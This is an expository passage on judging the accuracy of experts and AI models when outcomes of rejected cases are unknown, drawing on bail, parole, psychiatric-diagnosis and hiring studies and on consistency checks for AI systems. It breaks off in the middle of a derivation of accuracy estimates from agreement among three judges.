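The evidence is better when several judges handle similar cases. Many courts give each case to whichever judge is on duty, which is close to random assignment. Suppose a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 people and 120 reoffend, while a lenient judge releases 900 of another 1,000 and 216 reoffend. Outcomes are missing for only the 100 people the lenient judge detained, so if she had released everyone, between 21.6% and 31.6% would have reoffended.

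Apart from chance differences, the same range applies to the people the strict judge saw, so between 216 and 316 of them would reoffend if all were released. Of those he did release, 120 have reoffended. Therefore 96 to 196 of the 400 he refused, or 24% to 49%, would reoffend if released. Without the lenient judge's data, the range for those 400 would be 0 to 100%.

Researchers can narrow this further by extrapolating. Among released people, the reoffending rate is 20% for the judge who releases 60% and 24% for the judge who releases 90%. A straight line through those two points reaches 25.3% at a release rate of 100%. Extrapolating is fairly safe when there are dozens of judges and some release nearly everyone. If the most lenient judge releases 40%, most of the line is guesswork because there are no data for release rates above 40%.

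Researchers can compare an algorithm with the judges using a method that *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls contraction. They start with the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known. The algorithm ranks these people by predicted risk, and the researchers treat the riskiest 300 as if they had been jailed. They then count the reoffenders among the remaining 600 and compare the number with the strict judge's 120. If they count 90, the algorithm and the lenient judge together have outperformed the strict judge at the same release rate.

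Contraction needs no missing outcomes, because the algorithm only detains more of the people whom the lenient judge released. For the same reason, it can't test what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judge detained. Some of the algorithm's apparent success might also be due to the lenient judge, if she was unusually good at choosing which 100 people to detain.

### Bail decisions in New York City

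*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied these methods to bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Its data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only that risk, so the researchers trained a model to predict it from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

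The judges' decisions differed most from the model's predictions for the defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and been very reluctant to jail anyone.

Comparing judges helps to distinguish these explanations. If strict judges ranked defendants by risk and jailed people at a lower level of risk, the extra people they jailed would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The second group could have drawn all the extra people it jailed from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from there.

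Kleinberg and colleagues then used contraction to see what the second group could have achieved.

| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Fall in missed court dates from jailing 6.6 points more | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| A model trained on judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| A model trained on defendants' outcomes | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

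The model of the judge, in the middle row, made better decisions than the judges did. When a judge departed from the usual pattern, perhaps because of a defendant's demeanor in court, the decision was worse on average. Pooling many judges explains at most part of the model's advantage, because models fitted to individual judges also did better than the actual judges. The model trained on outcomes did better still, and the difference between 13.4% and 20.1% gives some idea of what developers lose when they can train only on expert decisions.

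The researchers also checked whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden risks. They trained a model on the people those judges had released and used it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the model's predictions would have been too low, but they were about right.

In a more ambitious simulation, the model made every release decision, including for people the judges had jailed. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes for those people from similar people who had been released. The model could cut missed court dates by 24.7% at the judges' release rate, or jail 42% fewer people with no more missed dates. When the researchers assumed the worst case, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, these reductions fell to about 14% and 19%. Some gain remained because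 most of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and those people's outcomes were on record.

A similar simulation on 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties also favored the model, but the researchers couldn't use contraction because the data didn't identify the judges. Another economist, Ashesh Rambachan, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. He estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

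Poor feedback may be part of the reason. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found that algorithms predicted reoffending better than people did, especially when the people didn't immediately learn whether they had been right.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The New York simulations assume that judges would do whatever the model recommended. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges already had an algorithm's advice and could ignore it. The city's 62 judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of 37,855 cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

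For each judge, the researchers measured how many of the people released missed court or were arrested again. They compared this with how the algorithm would have done alone at the same release rate, extrapolating from lenient judges to fill in the missing outcomes. They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though the second figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and bounded the outcomes for everyone else, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

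Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested. The estimated rate for all defendants, including those in jail, was 14.7%. If that estimate is right, the judges' selection was slightly worse than releasing defendants at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and this wasn't just luck. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the second half, after adjusting for statistical noise. Skilled and unskilled judges used the facts available to the algorithm in almost the same way, and models of the two groups' decisions performed about equally well. But the skilled judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the unskilled judges did worse than theirs. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money problems, and the unskilled ones put more weight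 on demographic facts such as race.

So a model of the judge does better than most of these judges and worse than a few. A supervisor might want to let only the skilled judges overrule the AI, but would have trouble identifying them without outcomes. Years on the bench, a law degree and political affiliation didn't predict skill. The only characteristic that did was a career in law enforcement, and judges who had one were less likely to be skilled.

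### Training on corrected data

Lenient judges can also help developers build a better model. A model that is a weighted sum of cues depends on only a few averages, such as the overall rate of misconduct and how strongly each cue is related to misconduct. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) estimated these averages for all defendants in New York City, including those in jail, by extrapolating from judges with high release rates. The resulting model's mean squared error was 12.1% lower than that of a conventional model trained only on released defendants.

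The same method let them remove a racial disparity. The conventional model rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points riskier than white defendants who would behave the same way if released. For a weighted sum, this gap is

Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …,

where each β is the weight on a cue and each Γ is the difference in that cue between Black and white defendants who would behave alike. Suppose biased policing has given Black defendants an average of 0.5 more prior convictions than white defendants who would behave the same, and the model adds 3 points per conviction. That cue then adds 1.5 points to the gap. Arnold and colleagues subtracted the racial difference from each cue before fitting the model. They couldn't have calculated it from released defendants alone, because judges may have released Black and white defendants by different standards.

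### Parole without lenient judges

Parole is harder, because boards refuse most prisoners. Laqueur and Copus built the UC Davis model, which predicts arrests among people released on parole in New York, for *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2022). They didn't know which commissioners had heard which case. Even if they had known, the board was releasing only about 20% of prisoners, so a commissioner who released twice as many would still have refused 60%, and the outcomes of releasing those prisoners would be unknown. They looked for evidence about refused prisoners in three other places.

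They began with 3,642 people who had a second hearing after a refusal, usually two years later. If the board had refused them for damning reasons that weren't in the data, it should have refused nearly all of them again. Based on a model of the board's decisions, their average chance of release at the first hearing was 20%, and the board released 24% at the second. This suggests that hidden reasons didn't play a large part in the refusals, but it doesn't show how dangerous these people were.

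The researchers checked the model against 6,784 people who never got parole and left prison when their sentences ran out, typically nine months after their last hearing. The model predicted their overall arrest rate well. It predicted that 9% would be arrested for a violent felony within three years, and 11.7% were. The check can't cover many of the people convicted of murder, because a sentence of 15 years to life never runs out.

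The last check used a policy change in 2017, when the board's release rate rose to 31% after bad publicity and the appointment of new commissioners. The model predicted that 15% of those released that year would be arrested within 12 months, and 17.6% were. If the whole difference came from people the old board would have refused, their risk was about 50% higher than predicted.

The model therefore seems to underestimate somewhat the risk posed by prisoners who were refused parole. To allow for this, Laqueur and Copus repeated their analysis assuming that the model underestimates that risk by half.

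| | Board's decisions in 2015 | Release by predicted risk, if the model is right | Release by predicted risk, if refused prisoners are twice as risky as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share released without raising arrest rates | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Arrested within three years, at the board's release rate | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Arrested for a violent felony within three years, at the board's release rate | 6% | 2% | 3% |

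Even in the last column, the board could have released more than twice as many people with no rise in the arrest rate. But this doesn't prove the commissioners were bad at judging risk, because the law also let them consider how serious the original crime was. After release, about 1% of people convicted of second-degree murder were rearrested for violence, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. A board that keeps murderers in prison may know they are unlikely to kill again but still think they deserve more punishment. An AI trained on the board's decisions would learn the same policy.

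### Accidents that exposed rejected cases

In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in favor of Johnnie Baxstrom, whom New York had held in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended, without the review that other patients received. The state then moved 967 patients in a similar position to ordinary psychiatric hospitals. Psychiatrists had considered these patients too dangerous to move, and normally no one would have learned whether they were right.

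The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years. About 20% assaulted someone, and about 3% went back to a secure hospital. A separate follow-up tracked 121 who had returned to the community, for an average of two and a half years. Nine were convicted of a crime, and only one of those convictions was for violence.

This is strong evidence that most of these patients didn't need a secure hospital in 1966. It is weaker evidence about the original judgments, because many of the patients were middle-aged by then and had spent years in confinement. Some may have been dangerous when they arrived. In some cases, the psychiatrists may also have kept a patient on the basis of an old assessment without making a new prediction.

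In 1979 the University of Texas Medical School at Houston had already chosen its 150 new students when the state legislature told it to take 50 more. The school had interviewed about 800 applicants, and those still available were near the bottom of its ranking. DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987 that the 50 did about as well as the original 150 in their courses, clinical work and first year as doctors, and were as likely to graduate. The researchers attributed most of the difference in the two groups' rankings to the interviews.

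These 50 students provide information that Einhorn and Hogarth's recruiter never gets about how rejected applicants would have performed. But the groups are too small to rule out a modest difference. If about 80% of each group graduated, the true rates could easily differ by 10 points. All 800 applicants were also good enough on paper to get an interview, so the result doesn't show that the school could have admitted people at random from everyone who applied.

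Accidents like these are valuable because the experts didn't choose which of their rejections to reverse. A supervisor can look for similar events in an institution's history, such as a court order, a sudden expansion or a month when a computer fault accepted everyone. But such events are rare and may have happened under conditions that no longer apply.

### Deliberate trials

An institution can get the same information by reversing some of its refusals at random. Suppose the board in the first example releases a random 40 of the 400 prisoners it refused, and 14 reoffend. That is 35%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The reoffending rate for all 1,000 prisoners is then probably between 20% and 32%, whereas without the random releases it could have been anywhere from 12% to 52%. This method doesn't require a lenient judge, and it works even if the board acted on facts that aren't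 in the file.

Few institutions have gone this far. More often, researchers vary the information that decision-makers receive. In a 1981 Philadelphia experiment described by Kleinberg and colleagues, researchers gave guidelines based on statistical predictions to a randomly chosen half of 16 bail judges. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more closely than the other judges' did. This shows that the guidelines changed decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

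Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, studied what happened when Pennsylvania's parole board began to receive forecasts of whether each prisoner would be arrested. During the second half of 2012, some forecasts arrived too late for the hearing, and Berk used those cases for comparison. This was not a randomized experiment, although Laqueur and Copus call it one. The two groups were alike in most ways, but 54% of prisoners with a forecast were flagged for a violent offense and only 34% of those without. The board paroled 58% of prisoners at their first hearing when it had a forecast and 62% when it didn't.

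Berk compared arrests among 10,381 people paroled before and after the forecasts came into general use, allowing for a steady trend over time. For every 100 parolees with no arrest, the number arrested for a nonviolent crime fell from about 48 to 39, and the number arrested for a violent crime from about 5 to 3. The forecasts may well have caused these declines, but other changes at the same time could also have contributed, including the effort to teach board members how to use forecasts. A board that paroles slightly fewer people should also expect somewhat fewer arrests.

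Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) reports a much larger trial in hiring. The trial randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters then read or heard the results and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work, and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later.

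Since starts and one-month retention rose by about the same proportion, people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay a month as those hired after a human one. The firm therefore got more employees who stayed at least a month from the same number of applicants. It could learn this without knowing how rejected applicants would have done, because the trial compared two complete hiring procedures, not individual decisions. But humans made the final decision in every group, so the trial tested the AI as an interviewer and didn't test whether an AI can judge who will be good at the job.

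### What randomizing costs

The main objection to a parole lottery is that someone may be hurt. In the example above, 14 of the 40 people released at random reoffend, and their victims never agreed to take part in an experiment. The other 26, who would have stayed in prison without the lottery, go home and commit no crime. The board's ordinary practice harms people like them by keeping them in prison, but this harm attracts less attention because nobody can tell which prisoners they are.

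In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants and the strictest fifth released about 61%, so a defendant's freedom could depend on who was working that day. This works somewhat like an unintended lottery, and using those differences for research adds no risk. A new lottery does add risk, and it is easier to defend if it covers only borderline cases, where the board has little idea which decision is better. But it then provides no information about the people the board refuses without hesitation, and a shared error could go unnoticed in those cases. Releasing someone at random is also much easier to justify than randomly jailing someone a judge would have freed.

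A milder option is to randomize the advice and leave the decision to the judge. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions rose by 30–40% in marginal cases. If a court showed such recommendations in a random half of those cases, it would see outcomes for some people who would otherwise have gone to jail, and a judge would still approve every release.

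Albright's finding also implies that if every judge follows the same AI, their release rates will converge, and researchers will no longer have lenient judges to learn from. Before the AI comes into general use, a supervisor who expects to need these methods should record who decided each case and what they would have decided without the AI.

A trial may be impossible when the outcome is rare. Suppose a hospital wanted to know whether sending certain patients home raised their risk of suicide from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. It would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and if the risk did double, about 23 more people would die in the group sent home. Trials are much easier in hiring. A large company could take on a few dozen rejected applicants every year, and the main cost would be some wasted wages.

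### When the recovered outcome is the wrong one

All of these methods recover the recorded outcome, which may only be a proxy, as arrest is for crime. Suppose 30% of the people released in each of two neighborhoods commit a crime. Police catch 60% of offenders in one and 40% in the other, so the arrest rates are 18% and 12%. A perfect lottery would recover these rates, and a model trained on them would rate people from the first neighborhood as 50% riskier, although both groups are equally likely to offend.

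The New York bail results have a similar weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues call a missed court date a "crime", so their main result, a reduction in crime, is a reduction in missed dates. Some of the defendants who missed court fled, but others presumably forgot or couldn't get time off work. Even Arnold and colleagues' correction for racial bias treats defendants as alike if they would have the same recorded misconduct. If that record includes arrests, and police are quicker to arrest Black defendants for the same behavior, the correction will leave that bias in place.

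One response is to choose outcomes that depend less on police discretion. Laqueur and Copus looked separately at arrests for violent felonies, citing research in which racial differences in arrests for violence roughly matched those in crime victims' reports. Another is to check several outcomes. The New York model, trained only on missed court dates, would also have reduced rearrests by 11% and rearrests for violent crime by 15%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results whether they counted missed court dates, new arrests or only arrests for violent crime. Such agreement makes it less likely that the findings depend on a quirk of one measure. It is less reassuring about flaws the measures share, such as the dependence of every rearrest measure on the police.

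Hiring has the same problem, because how long someone stays is easy to record and how well they work often isn't. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires, judged mainly by how long the hires stayed. The AI interview trial measured whether people stayed a month, which does rule out some bad hires, such as those who quit in the first week. But a poor worker with no other offers may stay for years, while an excellent one leaves for a better job. A model trained to predict retention could learn to rank the poor worker higher, and a randomized trial that measured only retention would make this look like a success.

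## What consistency tests can show

A supervisor who can't learn any outcomes can still look for judgments that contradict each other. If a commissioner reads the same file twice and puts the prisoner's risk of reoffending at 20% on Monday and 60% on Friday, at least one estimate is wrong by 20 percentage points or more, whatever the true risk is.

Similar reasoning gives a minimum error rate for yes-or-no judgments. When two psychiatrists disagree about whether a patient has a disorder, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree about a share *d* of patients, their error rates must add up to at least *d*, so the average of the two is at least *d*/2. For example, if they disagree about 30% of patients, their average error rate is at least 15%.

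### The limit that reliability sets

Classical test theory, the standard statistical theory of measurement, gives a similar limit for correlations. It treats each rating as a stable part, which the judge would repeat, plus noise that is unrelated to the stable part or the outcome. Reliability is the stable part's share of the variance in the ratings, and it equals the correlation between two sets of ratings of the same cases. Since the noise can't help to predict the outcome,

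validity = (correlation between the stable part and the outcome) × √reliability.

No correlation can exceed 1, so validity can't exceed the square root of reliability. Collins's blog post *Noise* describes pathologists who rated the severity of the same biopsies twice. The correlation between their two sets of ratings was 0.63, so their validity was at most 0.79, the square root of 0.63.

A judge who remembers his first answer will seem more reliable than he is, which makes the limit on his validity look higher than it should. If two different judges make unrelated errors, the correlation between their ratings equals the product of their validities, so an excellent judge and a worthless one would have a correlation of zero. Low agreement among a hospital's psychiatrists therefore shows that the typical psychiatrist there has low validity, but one of them may still be very good.

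Removing noise raises the limit on validity. The average of four judges whose ratings correlate at 0.49 has a reliability of 0.79 and a limit of 0.89. A model of the judge has no noise, so its limit is 1, and the supervisor can't learn anything about its validity from its reliability.

### How a noise audit works

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in the book *Noise*, describe how doctors, judges and inspectors give different answers to identical cases. They recommend that organizations measure this with a noise audit. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarizes their procedure, which a parole board could follow like this:

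1. The board appoints a project manager, experts who know the work, and a senior sponsor who is responsible for the quality of its decisions.
2. The experts write cases that commissioners will accept as realistic. If the cases aren't credible, nobody will trust the results.
3. Before the study begins, the board's leaders raise any objections, commit to accepting the results, and say how much disagreement they expect.
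4. The commissioners all rate every case at the same time, without consulting each other. The organizers call it a decision-making study and promise not to reveal anyone's individual answers.
5. The commissioners fill out a questionnaire about which facts mattered most to them.
6. The project team measures the disagreement and looks for its causes.

Suppose three commissioners rate three prisoners on a 100-point risk scale:

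| | Prisoner 1 | Prisoner 2 | Prisoner 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner A | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Commissioner B | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Commissioner C | 30 | 80 | 40 | 50 |

Commissioner B rates every prisoner 20 points higher than A does. Differences in judges' average severity are called level noise. Commissioner C's average lies between the other two, but C thinks prisoner 2 is more dangerous than prisoner 3, while A and B think the opposite. Differences in how judges respond to particular cases are called pattern noise. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the formula that combines them:

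system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

In the table this is 200 = 67 + 133, so a rating is typically about 14 points from that prisoner's average rating. If the board repeats some cases a month later, it can also estimate how much of the pattern noise is occasion noise, which comes from temporary influences such as fatigue.

Audits often find more noise than managers expect. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that the premiums two underwriters at one insurance company set for the same customer typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. Collins reports average differences of 48% and 60% at two financial organizations, where more experienced staff did not seem less noisy. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed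 by 3.5 years.

Noise also affects the answer keys that researchers use to test AI. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) found that noise in human labels could change a person's estimated performance by almost 10% and ChatGPT's by more than 4%.

A noise audit can't detect shared error. If the ratings in the table were correct on average, adding 30 points to each would make them 30 points too high on average, but the level, pattern and system noise would stay the same.

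### How often psychiatrists agree

Psychiatrists tested the consistency of their diagnoses before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the 2013 edition of its diagnostic manual. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports results from 11 academic centers. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. The interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, according to *Part III*.

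The trials measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. When both clinicians make a yes-or-no diagnosis equally often, kappa equals the correlation between their diagnoses, so the validity of a typical clinician's diagnosis can be no higher than the square root of kappa.

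| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa | Highest possible validity |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, such as dementia | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.45 |

To see what a kappa of 0.28 means, suppose each clinician diagnoses major depression in 30% of patients, which is about the average for the sites that studied it. When one clinician makes the diagnosis, the other agrees about half the time, so they disagree on about 30% of all patients. If each patient either has the disorder or doesn't, one clinician is wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates must average at least 15%.

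Clinicians' judgment may not account for all of this disagreement. Patients can mention things in a second interview that they left out of the first. Many also had several disorders, and one clinician might diagnose both PTSD and depression while another might decide that PTSD explained all the symptoms.

In the trials, 14 of the 23 diagnoses with precise enough results had "good" or "very good" agreement, where "good" started at a kappa of 0.40. This standard was controversial. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, pointed out that a study of children's skin lesions had called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor".

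Having every interviewer ask the same questions can raise agreement. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for major depression among 60 people who took a structured interview twice. The field trials had different patients, so the interview may not explain the whole difference in agreement. A structured interview could also contain the wrong questions and still give consistent results. According to the field trials' report, doctors can reliably agree that a patient has a fever without having identified the disease.

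### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Consistency alone is easy to achieve. A commissioner who gives every prisoner a rating of 50 never contradicts himself, but his ratings are useless. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which *Performance-based assessment of expertise* proposes for identifying experts when no answer key exists, also takes into account whether a judge distinguishes between cases:

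CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

Inconsistency is the average variance among a judge's ratings of the same case. Discrimination is the variance among the judge's average ratings for different cases, multiplied by the number of times the judge rated each case.

Suppose a commissioner rates three prisoners twice, giving the first 18 and 22, the second 48 and 52, and the third 78 and 82. His discrimination is 1,800 and his inconsistency is 8, and dividing the first by the second gives him a CWS of 225. A colleague gives the same prisoners 30 and 50, 40 and 60, and 50 and 70. Her discrimination and inconsistency are both 200, so her CWS is 1, about what random ratings would produce.

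Suppose a third commissioner rates parole applicants by height, which the file always lists. He gives different ratings to people of different heights and gives the same person the same rating every time. His inconsistency is therefore zero and his CWS is infinite, although height is presumably almost useless for predicting who will reoffend.

The index doesn't add much to reliability. With two ratings per case, the usual estimate of reliability is

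(CWS − 1) / (CWS + 1),

so a CWS of 225 corresponds to a reliability of 0.99.

In tasks with known answers, such as mental arithmetic and golf putting, people with higher CWS scores tend to be more accurate. But people doing those tasks know what they are aiming for, whereas a parole commissioner may consistently rely on the wrong facts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of flying in different weather. In the first of their two studies, the groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly. The qualified pilots distinguished most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

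A supervisor could catch the commissioner who bases his decisions on height by giving him two files that differ only in height. The main method for testing an AI is also to change one thing at a time.

### Checks for an AI

Asking an AI the same question twice is a poor test, because a developer can lower its temperature until it gives nearly the same answer every time. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an AI judge (a model that evaluates other models' work) marked and categorized passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. Repeated runs agreed on the category 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the language. But for stories in Hausa, the judge scored only 0.08 out of 1 for exactly matching the passages and categories people marked. The people disagreed a lot with one another, so not every mismatch was the AI's mistake.

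More informative tests change the question in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer. For an AI that estimates the risk of arrest after parole, a supervisor could use these checks:

| Change to the question | What a consistent AI should do |
|---|---|
| Reword the file or change the order of its sections | Give the same risk |
| Add an irrelevant detail, such as the color of the folder | Give the same risk |
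| Ask for the chance of no arrest | Give a figure that adds up to 100% with the chance of an arrest |
| Ask about three years instead of one | Give the same risk or a higher one |
| Ask about violent crime only | Give the same risk or a lower one |

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for decisions whose correctness people can't judge. Software engineers already used similar checks, known as metamorphic tests. The checks use sets of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If an AI's answers aren't related in that way, at least one of them must be wrong.

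One consistency test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, at least one of these changes moved the program's evaluation by more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 0.09%, it moved by more than 0.5. So even a program far more capable than its supervisors can make errors that a beginner could recognize.

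Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made the suspects' records better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

Some of these 78 decisions may not be errors if the only question is how likely the suspect is to reoffend. The researchers made some records worse by changing the charge from a misdemeanor to a felony, but a more serious crime doesn't always mean a higher risk. Among people paroled in New York, murderers were much less likely than burglars to be rearrested for violence. A supervisor who requires predicted risk to rise with the seriousness of the crime would therefore penalize a model for some correct predictions.

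Tests that make random changes can also miss many failures. In a test on human rights cases, rewording a random fact rarely changed the model's decision, but rewording the fact the model weighted most reversed half of its findings that no violation had occurred. Finding that fact required looking inside the model, which outside supervisors often can't do.

Later models still fail such checks, though larger and newer ones tend to do better. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. Overall accuracy usually changed modestly, but on some tests the models switched between right and wrong answers for more than 23% of questions. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), adding informal filler words to a text reversed about 12% of a Llama model's decisions and about 2% of a GPT model's.

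### When consistent answers are more accurate

Consistency can be evidence of accuracy when a model's errors come from uncertainty. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before each question and measured how much the models' answers changed. They calculated how often a correct answer was more stable than an incorrect one, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 92% for arithmetic word problems, 82% for short factual questions and 60% for high school statistics. The models' own stated confidence did little better than chance on all six tests.

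*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures a model's inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against it. If a model gives each of two opposing candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, a bettor can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the first candidate wins and one that pays $1 if the second does. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. More consistent models made better forecasts, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks.

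More consistent models can be less accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of −0.51 between smaller models' accuracy and the consistency of their answers to reworded questions. Among larger models, the correlation was positive, at 0.79.

An AI trained on expert decisions could pass every check in the table and still repeat the experts' errors. If it has copied a parole board's overestimate of the risk posed by prisoners with old burglary convictions, it can give them the same inflated risk however the supervisor words the file. It can also estimate a higher risk over three years than over one, and give chances of arrest and no arrest that add up to 100%.

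An AI that ignores the file would also pass the wording checks, so a supervisor should also change facts that ought to matter. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) corrupted the data in 138 classification tasks, and an AI judge's accuracy changed measurably in only 49. In the other tasks, the judge may have relied on shortcuts or memorized associations. A supervisor without an answer key couldn't measure accuracy, but could see whether the AI's answers changed.

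If the rule behind a check is true, a failed check proves that the AI made an error, but not which answer was wrong. A pass removes one reason for distrust, but the answers may still share an error. Checks are still useful for deciding what experts should examine. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used a series of checks to choose AI judges for a dental hygiene coach, and found cut-off answers that the raw scores had hidden. They say that only independent grading by experts can show whether the judges' scores match expert judgment, and they had not yet done this grading.

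### Training a model to be consistent

If inconsistency proves error, a developer might try to reduce error by training the model to be consistent. Suppose an AI estimates a prisoner's risk at 20% with one wording and 40% with another. For any two answers to the same question,

average squared error = (error of their average)² + (half the gap between them)².

Suppose an AI estimates the same risk at 20% the first time it is asked and 40% the second. If training makes it answer 30% both times, its average squared error falls by 100, whatever the true risk is. If the true risk is 60%, the error falls from 1,000 to 900. The answers have improved, but most of the error remains, and the supervisor no longer has the 20-point gap that showed something was wrong.

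The training might instead make the AI answer 20% both times, which would raise the squared error to 1,600. A check that only compares the answers would give a perfect score whether both were 20%, 30% or the correct 60%. *RoParQ* (2025), which aims to make models answer reworded questions alike, measures consistency by how much accuracy varies across three versions of each question. A model that gets all three versions wrong therefore counts as perfectly consistent on that question.

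Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. The table shows how often it seriously broke each rule:

| Rule | Ordinary instructions | Told to consider the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
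| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The last change could easily be due to chance, because it comes from only 51 sets of questions. But Paleka and colleagues found a similar problem when they built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks they designed the system to pass, but not on other checks, and were no more accurate.

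Both experiments changed how researchers used a model, not the model itself, so training the model might work better. A developer who tries this should leave some kinds of consistency check out of training, such as comparisons between one-year and three-year risks, and use them to test the result. The developer should also save the model's answers from before training, because the prisoners whose ratings changed most with the wording are good candidates for closer investigation, and the supervisor may be unable to identify them afterward.

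## Estimating accuracy from agreement between judges

When two psychiatrists disagree about a patient, a supervisor knows that one of them is wrong but not which one. With a third psychiatrist, the supervisor can work out how accurate each of them is from how often they agree, without knowing any outcomes, as long as all three make their errors independently.

### Three judges without an answer key

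Suppose three parole commissioners each judge, for a large number of prisoners, whether the prisoner would commit a violent crime if released. Code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and code the unknown truth in the same way. A commissioner's answer multiplied by the truth is +1 when the commissioner is right and −1 when the commissioner is wrong. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the average of this product is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In general, the average is

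a = 2 × accuracy − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who tosses a coin.

The supervisor can't calculate *a* directly, because that takes the truth. But the supervisor can multiply two judges' answers together, which gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so this product always equals the product of their two right-or-wrong scores. If their errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Writing c₁₂ for the average product of the first two judges' answers,

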